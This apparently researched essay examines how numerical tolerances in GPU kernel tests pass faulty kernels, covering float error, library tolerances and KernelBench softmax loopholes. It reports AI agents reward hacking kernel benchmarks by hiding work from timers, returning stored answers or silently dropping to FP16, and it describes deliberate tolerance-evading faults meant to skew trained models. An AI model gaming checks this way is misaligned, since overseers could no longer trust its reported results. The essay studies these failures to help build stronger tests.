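# Numerical tolerance as a loophole in testing machine-learning kernels

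## How a kernel is compared with a reference, and why exact equality fails

In machine learning, a kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU or similar chip. The operation might be a matrix product or the attention step in which a language model weighs the earlier words of a text. A neural network runs as a long sequence of kernels. Most researchers never write kernels because they describe the network in a library such as PyTorch, which supplies a kernel for each operation.

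The supplied kernels are general, which makes them slower. Each one reads its inputs from the chip's main memory and writes its results back, and for many operations these transfers take longer than the arithmetic. A programmer can avoid the transfers between operations by fusing several operations into one kernel. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, a benchmark for kernels that language models write, includes a task with a matrix product, a division, a sum and a scaling. One model fused all four, and the resulting kernel ran about three times as fast as PyTorch. Programmers can also speed up a kernel by fitting it to one chip or by doing the arithmetic with fewer digits. According to *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), state-of-the-art kernels still take expert teams months for each chip architecture.

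Training a network repeats three steps. The forward pass sends a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass works from the loss back to the first layer and computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An optimizer then moves each weight a small distance in the direction opposite to its gradient.

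Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where x is the input and W is the weight matrix. The forward kernel computes one matrix product. The backward pass receives g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and computes two more: Wᵀg, which it passes to the previous layer, and gxᵀ, the gradient for W. So most operations need a backward kernel as well as a forward one. An error in the backward kernel affects the weight update but not that step's predictions.

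### Floating-point formats

Chips store real numbers in floating-point formats, as a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a significand that holds the digits. With p bits of significand, rounding a real number z to the nearest stored value gives z(1 + ε), where the relative error |ε| is at most 2^-p. This limit is called the unit roundoff, u. The relative error can exceed it for very small numbers near the bottom of the format's range.

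| Format | Bits | Significand bits (p) | Unit roundoff | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 0.00000006 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 16 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 0.0005 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 2^-8 ≈ 0.004 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 4 | 2^-4 = 0.0625 | 448 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 3 | 2^-3 = 0.125 | 57,344 |

FP16 and BF16 divide their 16 bits differently between exponent and significand. BF16 has nearly the same range as FP32 but only about three significant decimal digits, compared with four for FP16 (Higham, 2018, *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16*). In the names of the FP8 formats, the number after E is the number of exponent bits, and the number after M is the number of stored significand bits.

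Kernels mix number formats. A typical matrix kernel reads BF16 inputs, adds up the products in an FP32 accumulator (the running total), and rounds to BF16 only when it stores the result. A precision plan specifies which format each intermediate value, accumulator and output must use. Two kernels for the same formula can follow different plans and have errors that differ by orders of magnitude.

### Why the order of a sum matters

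The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their magnitude. Near 10^8, FP32 values are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. As a result, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0 in FP32, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1, although the two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

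Changing the order of addition can change a floating-point sum even when there are only a few terms. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds eight numbers, four positive ones and their negatives, in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the program produces 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

Regrouping a sum lets a parallel chip compute it faster. To add 100 numbers, a kernel can give 20 each to five cores and then combine the five partial sums. Split-K does the same for matrix products by dividing the summed dimension among several cores. The best division depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, so two competent programmers will often choose different ones, and both kernels will be correct.

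A kernel can return the same bits every time it runs on the same data, yet give a different answer when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines ran one BF16 matrix product 1,000 times on the same data and got the same bits every time. But multiplying the first row of a matrix on its own gave results that differed by up to 1,669 from multiplying it along with 2,047 other rows, because the library divided the sum differently. (The inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so a single product could reach a million, and each output added up 4,096 of them.) People often attribute such differences to GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. That does affect kernels that let every core add to a shared total as it finishes. The common example in language models is the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel.

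A test that required identical bits would therefore reject most legitimate rewrites. Engineers can get identical bits by fixing the order of every sum in both programs, and some do for reproducibility, but doing so rules out some of the reordering that makes kernels fast.

### The acceptance rule

What engineers use instead is a differential test. They run the new kernel and a trusted implementation, the reference, on the same inputs and compare the outputs element by element. PyTorch's *torch.testing* documents the usual rule. An element passes if

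|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is an absolute allowance and rtol one proportional to the reference value. The absolute part is there for references at or near zero, where a proportional allowance would shrink to nothing. By default PyTorch sets rtol to 0.016 for BF16, 0.001 for FP16 and 0.0000013 for FP32, with an atol of 0.00001 for all three. Inputs, reference and tolerance together make up the correctness check, which many papers call an oracle.

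Suppose the reference value is 2.0 in BF16. The allowance is 0.00001 + 0.016 × 2.0, or 0.03201. Just above 2.0, BF16 values go up in steps of 0.015625. An output two steps too high (2.03125) therefore passes, while one three steps too high (2.046875) fails.

The programmer drisspg (2025) compared the default tolerances with the largest error a single rounding can make in each format. The BF16 default, 0.016, was about 4 times that error, the FP16 default 2 times and the FP32 default 22 times. A search turned up no derivation of the exact figures. Some slack is necessary because both the kernel and the reference round more than once. The right amount depends on the operation, but the defaults are the same for every operation.

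A check can pass a wrong kernel (a missed fault) or fail a correct one (a false alarm). *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) gives an example of a false alarm from RMSNorm, an operation that divides each row of numbers by its root mean square. For one element of the gradient, the kernel from the open-source library Liger-Kernel returned 0.00146484, very close to the value of about 0.00146491 from a reference in 64-bit arithmetic. PyTorch's own BF16 version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% off. If the rule uses PyTorch's value as the reference, the difference is 0.00035, about nine times the allowance of 0.00004, so the correct kernel fails because of the reference's error.

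A better reference removes that false alarm, but legitimate error still varies with the input. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the result is small while the rounding errors remain on the scale of the terms, so the relative error can be arbitrarily large. RMSNorm can also magnify all earlier errors, because it divides by a tiny number when the values in a row are close to zero.

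Shi measured the effect on the backward kernel for RMSNorm in BF16, setting atol and rtol to the same value and looking for the smallest one that passed every correct implementation. That value was 0.00625 on ordinary Gaussian random inputs and 0.125, twenty times as large, on rows close to zero. A tolerance of 0.00625 will therefore reject correct kernels when such rows appear, while 0.125 avoids those false alarms but also accepts a kernel whose outputs are 12% wrong on ordinary inputs. Values in between produce some of both errors. As long as one tolerance is used for all inputs, reducing false alarms means missing more faults. Computing a separate limit for each input avoids this trade-off.

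### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

The rule uses only the size of each difference, not its sign. This hardly matters for a kernel that runs once. But training runs the same kernel many thousands of times, and how fast errors accumulate then depends on their signs.

Suppose a computation rounds n times, and the i-th rounding adds an error δᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ is the quantity being rounded and |δᵢ| is at most u. If all the quantities have about the same size t, the total error can reach about n·u·t, but only when every error is as large as possible and all have the same sign. If the errors are instead independent and average zero, they largely cancel. Their variances add, so the total has a variance of at most about n·u²·t² and a typical size of at most about √n·u·t, just as a random walk of n steps typically ends about √n steps from its start.

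For decades, numerical analysts used the rule of thumb that rounding error typically grows with √n·u rather than the worst-case n·u, where n is the number of terms and u is the unit roundoff. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) made this rule rigorous. The two rates differ widely at the sizes neural networks use. For an inner product of 4,096 terms with a BF16 accumulator, n·u is 16, so the worst-case bound allows an error many times larger than the sum. The square-root figure is 0.25, which is poor but still informative. With an FP32 accumulator, the two figures are 0.00024 and 0.000004.

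Biased rounding errors, which tend to fall in one direction, accumulate at the faster rate. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with π. If π is rounded to 3.142, every copy is too large by about 0.00041, and the sum of 10,000 copies is too large by about 4.1, even when the addition is exact. Stochastic rounding gives 3.142 with a probability of 59% and 3.141 otherwise, so that the average is correct. A single copy is then typically off by slightly more than before, but the typical error of the sum is only about 0.05.

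Bias also arises naturally in real kernels. Higham and Mary note that repeated operands produce the same rounding error each time, which breaks the assumption of independence. Bias can also come from stagnation, where a running total grows so large that adding new terms no longer changes it. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) describes an experiment that adds up to 6,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 in FP16, and the error climbs steeply once the total reaches this point. From 2,048 upwards, neighbouring FP16 values are at least 2 apart, so adding anything less than 1 changes nothing. The true total of 6,000 such numbers is near 3,000, but the computed total stays at 2,048.

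Two kernels can both pass a tolerance test with equally large errors on any one call, even if one kernel's errors are random and average zero while the other's have a constant bias. If errors simply added up over 10,000 training steps, the random error would grow by a factor of about 100 and the biased error by a factor of 10,000. This arithmetic doesn't predict that a training run will fail, because later gradients respond to earlier mistakes and can undo them. It does show why a biased kernel can be a concern even when it passes every test.

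### Kernels written for a reward

All of this was true when only people wrote kernels. Language models now write them too, often in a loop that rewards passing the check. *Ask, Don't Equip* lists several models trained by reinforcement learning to produce kernels, along with deployments across whole production systems. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a set of kernels with no hand-written code, including one for sparse attention that ran 1,101 times as fast as its PyTorch reference, compared with 52 times for the FlashInfer library's kernel.

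*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel problems, in which a kernel scores zero if it fails the correctness check and is otherwise scored only on speed. An error within the tolerance therefore doesn't lower the score, and it raises the score if it makes the kernel faster.

Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. Most of the tricks they list involve the clock, such as hiding work from the timer or returning a stored answer, but in one the agent computed an FP32 problem in FP16 and converted the result back to FP32. Rounding once to FP16 introduces a relative error of at most 0.0005. KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01 is twenty times larger than that error, and PyTorch's FP32 default is about 375 times smaller than it. NVIDIA's team responded by tightening its tolerances, but still permits the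 lower precision where the result meets them, reasoning that some problems do not need all 32 bits. That seems reasonable, but it means that the tolerance alone determines whether lower precision counts as an optimization or a cheat.

Some machine-written code is already used to train large models. The clearest documented example comes from AlphaEvolve, a coding agent in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program and automated evaluators score them. Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, *AlphaEvolve*, states that the agent sped up an important kernel in Gemini's architecture by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The developers' technical paper, also titled *AlphaEvolve*, gives the same figures and adds that the change is in production.

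The kernel multiplies matrices in tiles, and the paper says that AlphaEvolve rewrote only the heuristic that chooses the tile sizes. The developers collected input shapes from real users of the kernel, searched on half of them and tested the winning heuristic on the other half. For correctness, they relied on the argument that the kernel stayed correct by construction because the agent changed the tiling and left the mathematical operation alone. The argument is good, but it doesn't guarantee identical output, since a new tile size can regroup the partial sums and so change the last digits. Changing the tile size does not, however, let the agent switch to a lower-precision format.

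In a second AlphaEvolve project, the agent directly edited compiler-generated code for FlashAttention and made the kernel 32% faster. This kernel is used for inference, so it cannot affect any weights, whereas the best-known machine-made change to a training kernel never depended on a tolerance for its safety. The developers compared the numerical output of each proposed FlashAttention change with that of the unmodified code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Such expert review is hardly practical for every kernel in a pipeline that produces thousands.

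How strongly a passing result suggests that a kernel is correct depends on how a fault would have arisen. An accidental fault, such as a wrong memory offset or an accumulator in the wrong format, produces an error that falls inside or outside the tolerance by chance, because its author did not have the check in mind. Engineers can estimate how many such faults a check misses by planting some and counting those that pass.

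A search that rewards speed can select for faults without anyone intending them. When it generates hundreds of candidates, discards those that fail the check and keeps the fastest, a shortcut whose error stays within the tolerance has an advantage over code that does the full computation. The surviving faults therefore tend to be the kinds the check is worst at detecting, rather than a random sample, so a miss rate measured on planted mistakes will probably understate how often the check misses them.

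A deliberate fault is an error that a person or model writes into a kernel to change how the trained model turns out, and designs to stay within the tolerance. The exploits on NVIDIA's list all aim for speed, or the appearance of it, rather than a change in the trained model. Someone planting a deliberate fault could also take advantage of inputs the check doesn't test. KernelBench, for example, tries five sets of random inputs at fixed shapes. A kernel could be accurate on inputs like those and lose precision only on near-zero rows, where the RMSNorm figures show that even correct kernels disagree.

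## How production kernel libraries choose their tolerances

PyTorch's default tolerances seem to come from observation rather than from error analysis. A comment above the table of defaults in the source code points to an analysis made by logging the library's own tests. PyTorch's documentation calls the defaults strict and encourages users to set their own. When the output and reference have different formats, the comparison uses the larger of the two tolerances, so a BF16 output gets the BF16 tolerance even against an FP32 reference.

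Library developers set their own tolerances, and some are very large. Shi found a test in vLLM, a program for running language models, with atol and rtol both set to 0.5. If an element's correct value was 1, the test accepted anything from 0 to 2. AMD's kernel library aiter hard-coded an atol of 100 in its tests for mixture-of-experts layers, in which each word passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Liger-Kernel's BF16 test for SwiGLU, a common activation layer, sets atol to 10,000. That allowance applies to every element, so hardly any finite error could fail the test unless the layer's outputs run to many thousands.

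Whether a tolerance is loose depends on the number format. In *fp8 acceptable accuracy threshold*, a question on PyTorch's forum, a developer asks why an FP8 test uses an rtol of 0.05 and an atol of 0.07, and later concludes that 0.05 is normal for FP8. That seems right, because a single rounding to E4M3, an FP8 format, can cause a relative error of 0.0625. In FP16, 0.05 is about 100 times the largest relative error of a single rounding.

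### A bug that vLLM's test missed

The vLLM test with the tolerance of 0.5 covered Mamba2, a kind of language model that carries a running state from word to word instead of using attention. vLLM serves many requests at once by packing their texts together (continuous batching), and its Mamba2 kernels process the packed texts in fixed-size chunks, so a text can start in the middle of a chunk. It can also have an initial state, for example when vLLM has already processed its first part. If a text with an initial state started inside a chunk longer than one tile (the block the kernel handles at a time), the kernel used a wrong memory offset and returned corrupted outputs.

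The tolerance was 0.5 for all chunk sizes except 8 and 256. The test also compared only one channel of one head, and it had no BF16 case with continuous batching. In August 2025 vLLM's developers corrected the offset and cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01, depending on sequence length.

The developers' test missed the bug because it checked too little of the output and too few kinds of input. The loose tolerance of 0.5 was probably not the main reason. Shi replayed the old kernel with the old test's tolerances and detected the fault in 75 of 80 runs.

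A second fault on the same path remained for about four weeks after the test was made stricter. The kernel applied the wrong decay to the initial state when a text started inside one chunk and continued into the next. In 90 runs with such layouts, a test with a tolerance of 0.01 caught this fault 51 times, but it also failed the fully corrected kernel 35 times.

### More loosening than tightening

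Shi searched the full histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, up to October 1, 2026, for changes to tolerances in test code. These were atol, rtol and thresholds for cosine similarity, which measures whether two outputs point in the same direction. An automatic detector found 247 commits with such changes. It classified 125 as loosening a tolerance and 70 as tightening one, with 13 counted in both groups. The other 65 only replaced a number with a formula.

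Such a detector makes mistakes, so the study checked random samples of 40 reported loosenings and 40 reported tightenings against the actual code changes. The coding agent Codex made the first judgments, and Shi reviewed all 80. Of the sampled reports, 35 loosenings and 25 tightenings were real. Scaling the detector's counts by these shares gives about 109 loosenings and 44 tightenings, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. With samples this small, the true ratio could easily be 2 or 3, but tightenings are very unlikely to have been more common.

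The count doesn't show how many of the loosenings were mistakes. Some presumably corrected tolerances that had been failing good kernels. Still, of the 397 BF16 rtol values written as plain numbers in the libraries' current tests, 178 (45%) are at least as large as PyTorch's default of 0.016.

One reason to expect tolerances to loosen over time is that a false alarm blocks somebody's work until the test changes, while a missed fault goes unnoticed. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, adds that tests fail intermittently when correct kernels sit at the edge of a tolerance, and developers end up disabling those tests.

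False alarms are common enough to create this pressure. Shi ran correct kernels from vLLM and two training-kernel libraries, Liger-Kernel and Unsloth, and counted how often they failed fixed-tolerance checks. The main inputs were Gaussian, heavy-tailed, or Gaussian with a few outlier channels. Shi also ran the normalization kernels from Liger-Kernel and Unsloth on a separate set of inputs with rows close to zero.

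| Tolerance | Liger-Kernel | Unsloth | vLLM | Rows close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's defaults | 24.0% | 22.6% | 100% | 46.7% |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 23.9% |
| Each library's own tests | 4.5% | 0% | 31.2% | 14.6% |

The vLLM figure in the last row is for the tolerances the developers tightened after the Mamba2 bug. At those tolerances, almost a third of correct runs on these inputs fail. If somebody added such inputs to the project's test, loosening the tolerances again would be the easiest way to make it pass.

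Much of the trouble comes from inaccurate reference values. In the RMSNorm example described earlier, the correct Liger kernel failed because PyTorch's BF16 value for the gradient was 24% off, which is typical of RMSNorm. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected all 80 correct runs in each 16-bit configuration of RMSNorm and of rotary embedding, which encodes the positions of words.

Computing the reference in 64 bits removes the reference's own error, but the measured error still depends on the input, which is what produced the twentyfold spread for RMSNorm. Shi also tried inputs that had not been used to set any tolerance. Some rows held values near 1,000 that differed by only about 1, so the large parts cancelled during normalization. On these rows, 39% of correct runs failed under the libraries' own tolerances. On tiny inputs only 0.2% failed, but atol was so much larger than the outputs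 that a relative error of any size could pass.

### Deriving a limit from the number format

A proposal for aiter would replace the hard-coded 100 with a calculation. As Shi gives it, the rule is

rtol = f · max(u_c, u_o, K · u_acc)

atol = f · 2^⌊log₂ max|r|⌋ · max(u_c, 2u_o, K · u_acc)

Here u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs of the compute, output and accumulator formats. K is the number of products in each sum, max|r| is the largest absolute reference value, and f is a safety factor. The power of two in the second line is max|r| rounded down to a power of two.

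For example, a matrix product might have BF16 inputs and outputs, an FP32 accumulator, sums of 4,096 products and a largest output of 300. The BF16 roundoff is 2^-8, much larger than K · u_acc, which is 4,096 × 2^-24 = 2^-12. With f = 1, rtol is therefore 2^-8, or about 0.004. The largest power of two below 300 is 256, so atol is 256 × 2 × 2^-8 = 2. This equals the gap between neighbouring BF16 values around 300 and is one-fiftieth of the old constant.

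If the accumulator is also BF16, the worst-case bound K · u_acc is 16 for sums of this length, so the same calculation allows an error of 16 times the reference value. The rule is therefore useful for checking a kernel with a precise accumulator, but almost useless when the precision plan specifies a coarse one and the sums are long.

Scaling atol to the largest output also allows the same absolute error in every element. This is reasonable when small outputs come from large terms cancelling. But in the example above, a kernel could return 2.5 for an element whose correct value is 0.5 and still pass.

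With f = 1, the formula raised no false alarms on Shi's rows close to zero, where all the tolerances in the table did badly. It rejected 3.3% of correct Liger runs and 8.7% of correct Unsloth runs on the main inputs, and 97% of correct vLLM runs. Most of the rejected Liger runs were in FP32 SwiGLU, possibly because the formula has no term for functions such as the exponential, which GPUs only approximate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the formula, which was written for mixture-of-experts layers with f left adjustable. A larger f would raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

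### Measuring against a low-precision baseline

Another approach sets the tolerance by measuring the error of a standard implementation instead of predicting it. The tester computes the result with the new kernel, a standard implementation in the same low precision (the baseline), and a more precise reference. The kernel passes if its error, measured against the reference, is not much larger than the baseline's.

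The attention kernel FlashAttention-3 has a test of this kind. The rule is

max|kernel − reference| ≤ 2 · max|baseline − reference| + a

with PyTorch's attention as the baseline. According to the code in Hugging Face's *test flash attn*, the factor rises from 2 to 3 when the kernel uses softcap, an option that limits the size of attention scores. The small allowance a comes from a neat trick. The test adds 0.3 to the reference output and subtracts it again, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic. Whatever difference remains is rounding noise, and a is twice its largest value. Without this term, a baseline that happened to match the reference exactly would leave the kernel no room at all.

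PyTorch's *test flex attention* tests compiler-generated attention kernels. It checks the mean error instead of the largest error and uses an adjustable "fudge factor". A programmer has left a reminder in the code to make the check stricter. A mean can hide a serious local fault. If one element in 10,000 has an error 1,000 times the usual size, the mean rises by only about 10%.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) combines several measures in its tests for Neuron, the software development kit for its own AI chips. Its *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines* explain that the older practice of choosing one threshold is hard to get right because a reasonable relative error is about 0.00001 for a single operation but 0.01 for a full model. For attention, the error also grows exponentially with the range of the weights. The tests still run a fixed 1% check, but they only log a failure.

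The deciding check runs ten inputs through the module on Amazon's chip in BF16 and through the standard module in both BF16 and FP32. It measures the errors of the two BF16 versions against the FP32 output, pools them across inputs, and compares the chip's errors with those of the standard BF16 module, the baseline. To pass, a module must have a typical (root-mean-square) error no larger than the baseline's, or the two error distributions must overlap by at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. On every input, its largest error must also be less than five times the baseline's and its overall error less than three times. In one failing example, the typical error was 8.9 times the baseline's and the overlap was 0.84. AWS also describes an RMSNorm whose ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero, was 0.000001 instead of 0.00001. The chip's errors were consistently larger than the baseline's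 until engineers corrected the constant.

*Evaluating Numerical Accuracy in Mixed-Precision Computing by Dual-Delta Testing* (Xie, 2026) turns the idea into a general method. For each random input, the tester records the kernel's error and the baseline's error, both measured against a 64-bit result. Xie suggests measuring error as the largest value of |output − reference| / (1 + |reference|) over all elements. If the two sets of errors look alike, the kernel is as accurate as the baseline. In doubtful cases, a statistical test on the paired differences can show whether one implementation is consistently worse. With enough inputs, such a test will detect even a trivial difference, so the tester still has to decide how large a difference matters.

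The worked example compares PyTorch's FP16 matrix product on a GPU with the one on a CPU, using 1,000 random pairs of matrices. For 128 × 128 matrices, both had a mean error of 0.000457. Xie then lengthened the sums from 128 products to 4,096. The CPU's error rose only slightly, to 0.000477, while the GPU's rose to 0.031, about 65 times the CPU's. The cause was a PyTorch setting, on by default, that lets the GPU combine partial sums in reduced precision. After Xie switched it off, the GPU's error fell to 0.000477, the same as the CPU's.

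This is a real case of drifted arithmetic in a widely used library, with no programming error. A kernel with the GPU's error would fail PyTorch's FP16 defaults but pass a tolerance of 0.05. Comparison with a baseline can also miss such errors. If the tester had used the GPU product as the baseline, an equally imprecise kernel would have passed, and FlashAttention's factor of 2 would have allowed an error of about 0.06. For the RMSNorm gradient element where PyTorch's BF16 value was 24% off, the same factor would allow an error of 48%. The comparison needs a baseline that somebody has checked for accuracy, and a new fused operation may not have one.

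Like a fixed tolerance, these rules do not catch biased rounding errors. If a kernel's errors all have the same sign but are no larger than the baseline's, it passes the FlashAttention and AWS tests, and in Dual-Delta Testing it counts as equally accurate.

### Calibrating on correct runs

A tester who already has a correct kernel can measure its errors and set the tolerance just above them. Sarkar runs the correct kernel on many test cases, takes the largest absolute error in each, finds the value that 95% of the cases stay below, and multiplies it by 1.5:

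atol = 1.5 × 95th percentile of max|output − reference|

The reference is a 64-bit computation. Each combination of operation and format gets its own absolute tolerance (atol), and there is no relative tolerance (rtol). Using the 95th percentile instead of the maximum prevents one odd case from determining the result.

Sarkar applied this method to records from a set of 26 kernels, 10 of which contained faults of the kind that language models make. The calibrated tolerances were far lower than the hand-picked ones. For attention in FP16, atol fell from 0.05 to 0.000023, a factor of 2,184. It fell by a factor of 7 for layer normalization and 55 for an FP32 matrix product.

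Seven of the faulty kernels had a correct counterpart to calibrate on. With the hand-picked tolerances, the check rejected these seven in 1,805 of 2,467 test cases, or 73.2%. Calibrating the tolerances raised this to 2,034 cases, or 82.4%. It also raised false alarms on correct kernels from 0 to 20 out of 1,882 cases, mostly for operations whose normal error is very small.

Although the new tolerance is often more than 100 times tighter, it raised detection by only nine percentage points. Most of the gain came from faults in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, where the kernels mishandled the end of a row. In FP16, detection of one such fault rose from 28% to 66%. Some other faults were large enough for the old tolerance to catch, including one in RMSNorm that the check caught every time.

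Sarkar's companion paper, *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), reports that hand-picked tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times looser than a kernel's measured error. Even so, its checker used one fixed absolute tolerance for each operation and format. By varying the shapes and values of the inputs, it found all nine faulty kernels in an earlier version of the set and passed all 15 correct ones. As with vLLM's Mamba2 test, the choice of inputs seems to have mattered at least as much as the tolerance.

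Tolerances calibrated on one set of inputs can also fail correct kernels on another. Sarkar counted false alarms on the same cases used to set the tolerances, and lists a test on held-out runs as future work. Shi ran a similar test, calibrating by the same rule on Gaussian inputs of a single shape and then running correct kernels on the wider set of inputs. Against the PyTorch reference, the calibrated tolerances failed 32% of correct runs for Liger-Kernel, 31% for Unsloth and 41% for vLLM. They failed 90 to 100% of correct runs on rows with values close to zero.

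The narrow calibration set explains part of the gap between these figures and Sarkar's 1.1%, since Sarkar's cases included unusual shapes and deliberately difficult values. When Shi calibrated on the evaluation inputs, false alarms fell to 2.2% to 4.6%. But the resulting tolerances missed 16 of 44 planted faults in vLLM's kernels and 6 of 53 in Liger's. They also still failed 88% to 100% of correct runs on rows close to zero. Adding such rows to the calibration set would involve the trade-off described earlier, which Shi avoids by computing a separate limit for each input.

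## A softmax test that an all-zero output passes

KernelBench, the standard benchmark for machine-written kernels, applies the same tolerances to 250 very different tasks instead of calibrating them for each operation. In each task, a language model receives a small PyTorch program and must write a faster replacement that computes the same thing. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab divided the tasks into three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. The main score is the fraction of tasks on which the replacement is correct and its speedup over PyTorch exceeds a chosen threshold. To check correctness, KernelBench applies the usual tolerance rule to five random inputs of one fixed shape, with atol equal to rtol.

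In early 2025, even the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) reports that most frontier models can now pass most of the benchmark. Interest has shifted to how fast the kernels are.

Published accounts give different tolerances for KernelBench because its code changed. The original version set atol and rtol to 0.01, and *The FM Agent* (2025) describes tightening them to 0.0001 for its own tests. The newer code, which Agarwal, Garg and Singhal quote in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), uses 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for FP16 and BF16. Martínez and Sorensen, who tested version 0.1 of the benchmark, also give 0.0001 for FP32. But Shah and Shrestha call 0.01 the common setting in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026),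 and Du, Luu and colleagues used 0.01 in *Measuring the Checker* (2026) to measure how many planted faults KernelBench misses. The choice of tolerance doesn't affect the result for the task described next.

### Why zeros pass

Softmax turns a row of numbers x₁, …, x_N into positive shares that add up to 1:

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(x_N))

Level 1 problem 23 is to compute the softmax of every row of a matrix with 4,096 rows and N = 393,216 columns. The inputs are random numbers in [0, 1), so each exponential is at least 1 and less than e (about 2.718). The N exponentials in a row add up to at least N, so no output can exceed e/N (about 7 × 10^-6). The average output is exactly 1/N (about 2.5 × 10^-6) because the outputs in each row add up to 1.

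If a kernel writes zero everywhere, its error in each element equals the correct value, which is at most 7 × 10^-6, while atol alone allows 10^-4. The newer FP32 tolerance is about 39 times the average output, and the original one was about 3,900 times. The zeros would pass even with PyTorch's default FP32 tolerance, which has an atol of 10^-5.

More random draws cannot help, because the bound holds for every row of numbers in [0, 1). The Stanford lab compared 5 draws with 100 on a set of generated kernels, and every kernel that ran and returned the right shape either passed all the draws or failed all of them. The lab concluded that five were enough, but the same result would also be expected if every draw tested the same thing.

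Du and colleagues point to other faults that such inputs cannot reveal. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a kernel can leave it out without changing the output when every input is positive. Softmax kernels normally subtract the largest input in the row before taking exponentials, because e^x overflows FP32 once x exceeds about 88. With inputs below 1, a kernel that skips this step still produces the right answer.

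Martínez and Sorensen's suggestion that inputs up to 10 would expose the zeros seems too optimistic. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, the largest output is about 10/N, or 2.5 × 10^-5, which is still below the tolerance of 0.0001. The range would have to reach about 40. Standard normal inputs would work better, because a few large ones take a bigger share of the total. About six outputs in each row would then exceed the tolerance, and a single failing element is enough to reject a kernel. At the original tolerance of 0.01, the zeros would still pass.

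The AI evaluation group METR had already dropped KernelBench tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, as it describes in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025). KernelBench's developers repaired many of these tasks. According to Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, they also enlarged many Level 1 and 2 tasks, because some ran so briefly that the fixed overhead of launching a kernel made up most of the measured time.

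Softmax outputs generally get smaller as rows get longer. The task originally used rows of 16,384 normally distributed inputs, and an all-zero output would have passed at a tolerance of 0.01 but failed at 0.0001. The rows are now 24 times as long and the inputs are uniformly distributed, so an all-zero output passes even at 0.0001.

### Wrong kernels that passed

Martínez and Sorensen tested the check on generated kernels and on correct kernels to which they had added faults. Three wrong softmax kernels passed. One lacked a barrier, a point where threads wait for one another, so a thread could read a value from shared memory before another thread had written it. Another skipped half the positions when writing its results, and the third stored every value one place too far to the right.

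On a smaller matrix, the largest error was 0.00077 for the kernel that skipped positions and 0.00065 for the one that shifted values. Both would fail at a tolerance of 0.0001 but pass at 0.01. NVIDIA's Racecheck tool found the missing barrier without comparing any outputs. However, it also reported races in NVIDIA's own optimized matrix kernels, which were probably false alarms. It checks only the memory that threads share on the chip.

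Agarwal and colleagues found two machine-written softmax kernels that passed the benchmark without computing softmax correctly. They ran the benchmark in BF16, so the tolerance was 0.01. One kernel split each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so each row of its output added up to 384 instead of 1. The outputs were about 384 times too large but still only around 0.001, so they passed at the BF16 tolerance. The FP32 tolerance would have caught them. The kernel had a measured speedup of 1.741 times, and the researchers took it for their best result for two days.

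The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283x speedup. Each of its rows summed to about 0.0026 instead of 1, as they would if it had filled in 1,024 correct values per row and left the rest at zero. The researchers investigated only because the speedup was physically impossible. A softmax kernel has to read the whole matrix and write a result of the same size, and the chip's memory bandwidth limits how fast it can do that. KernelBench's automatic cheating detector looks for calls to ready-made library kernels, and neither kernel made any.

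These kernels did not come from a training run that rewarded speed, so they could have been ordinary mistakes that the scoring ranked as top results.

Out of 60 Level 1 tasks, Agarwal and colleagues found four on which a tensor of zeros passes in BF16, two of which it also passes in FP32:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros at 0.0001 (FP32) | Zeros at 0.01 (BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0000040 | pass | pass |
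| Frobenius norm | 0.000040 | pass | pass |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | fail | pass |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | fail | pass |

The two norm tasks divide numbers by the square root of a sum of squares, so their outputs shrink as the sum includes more terms, much as softmax outputs do. The minimum of many random numbers in [0, 1) is also close to zero.

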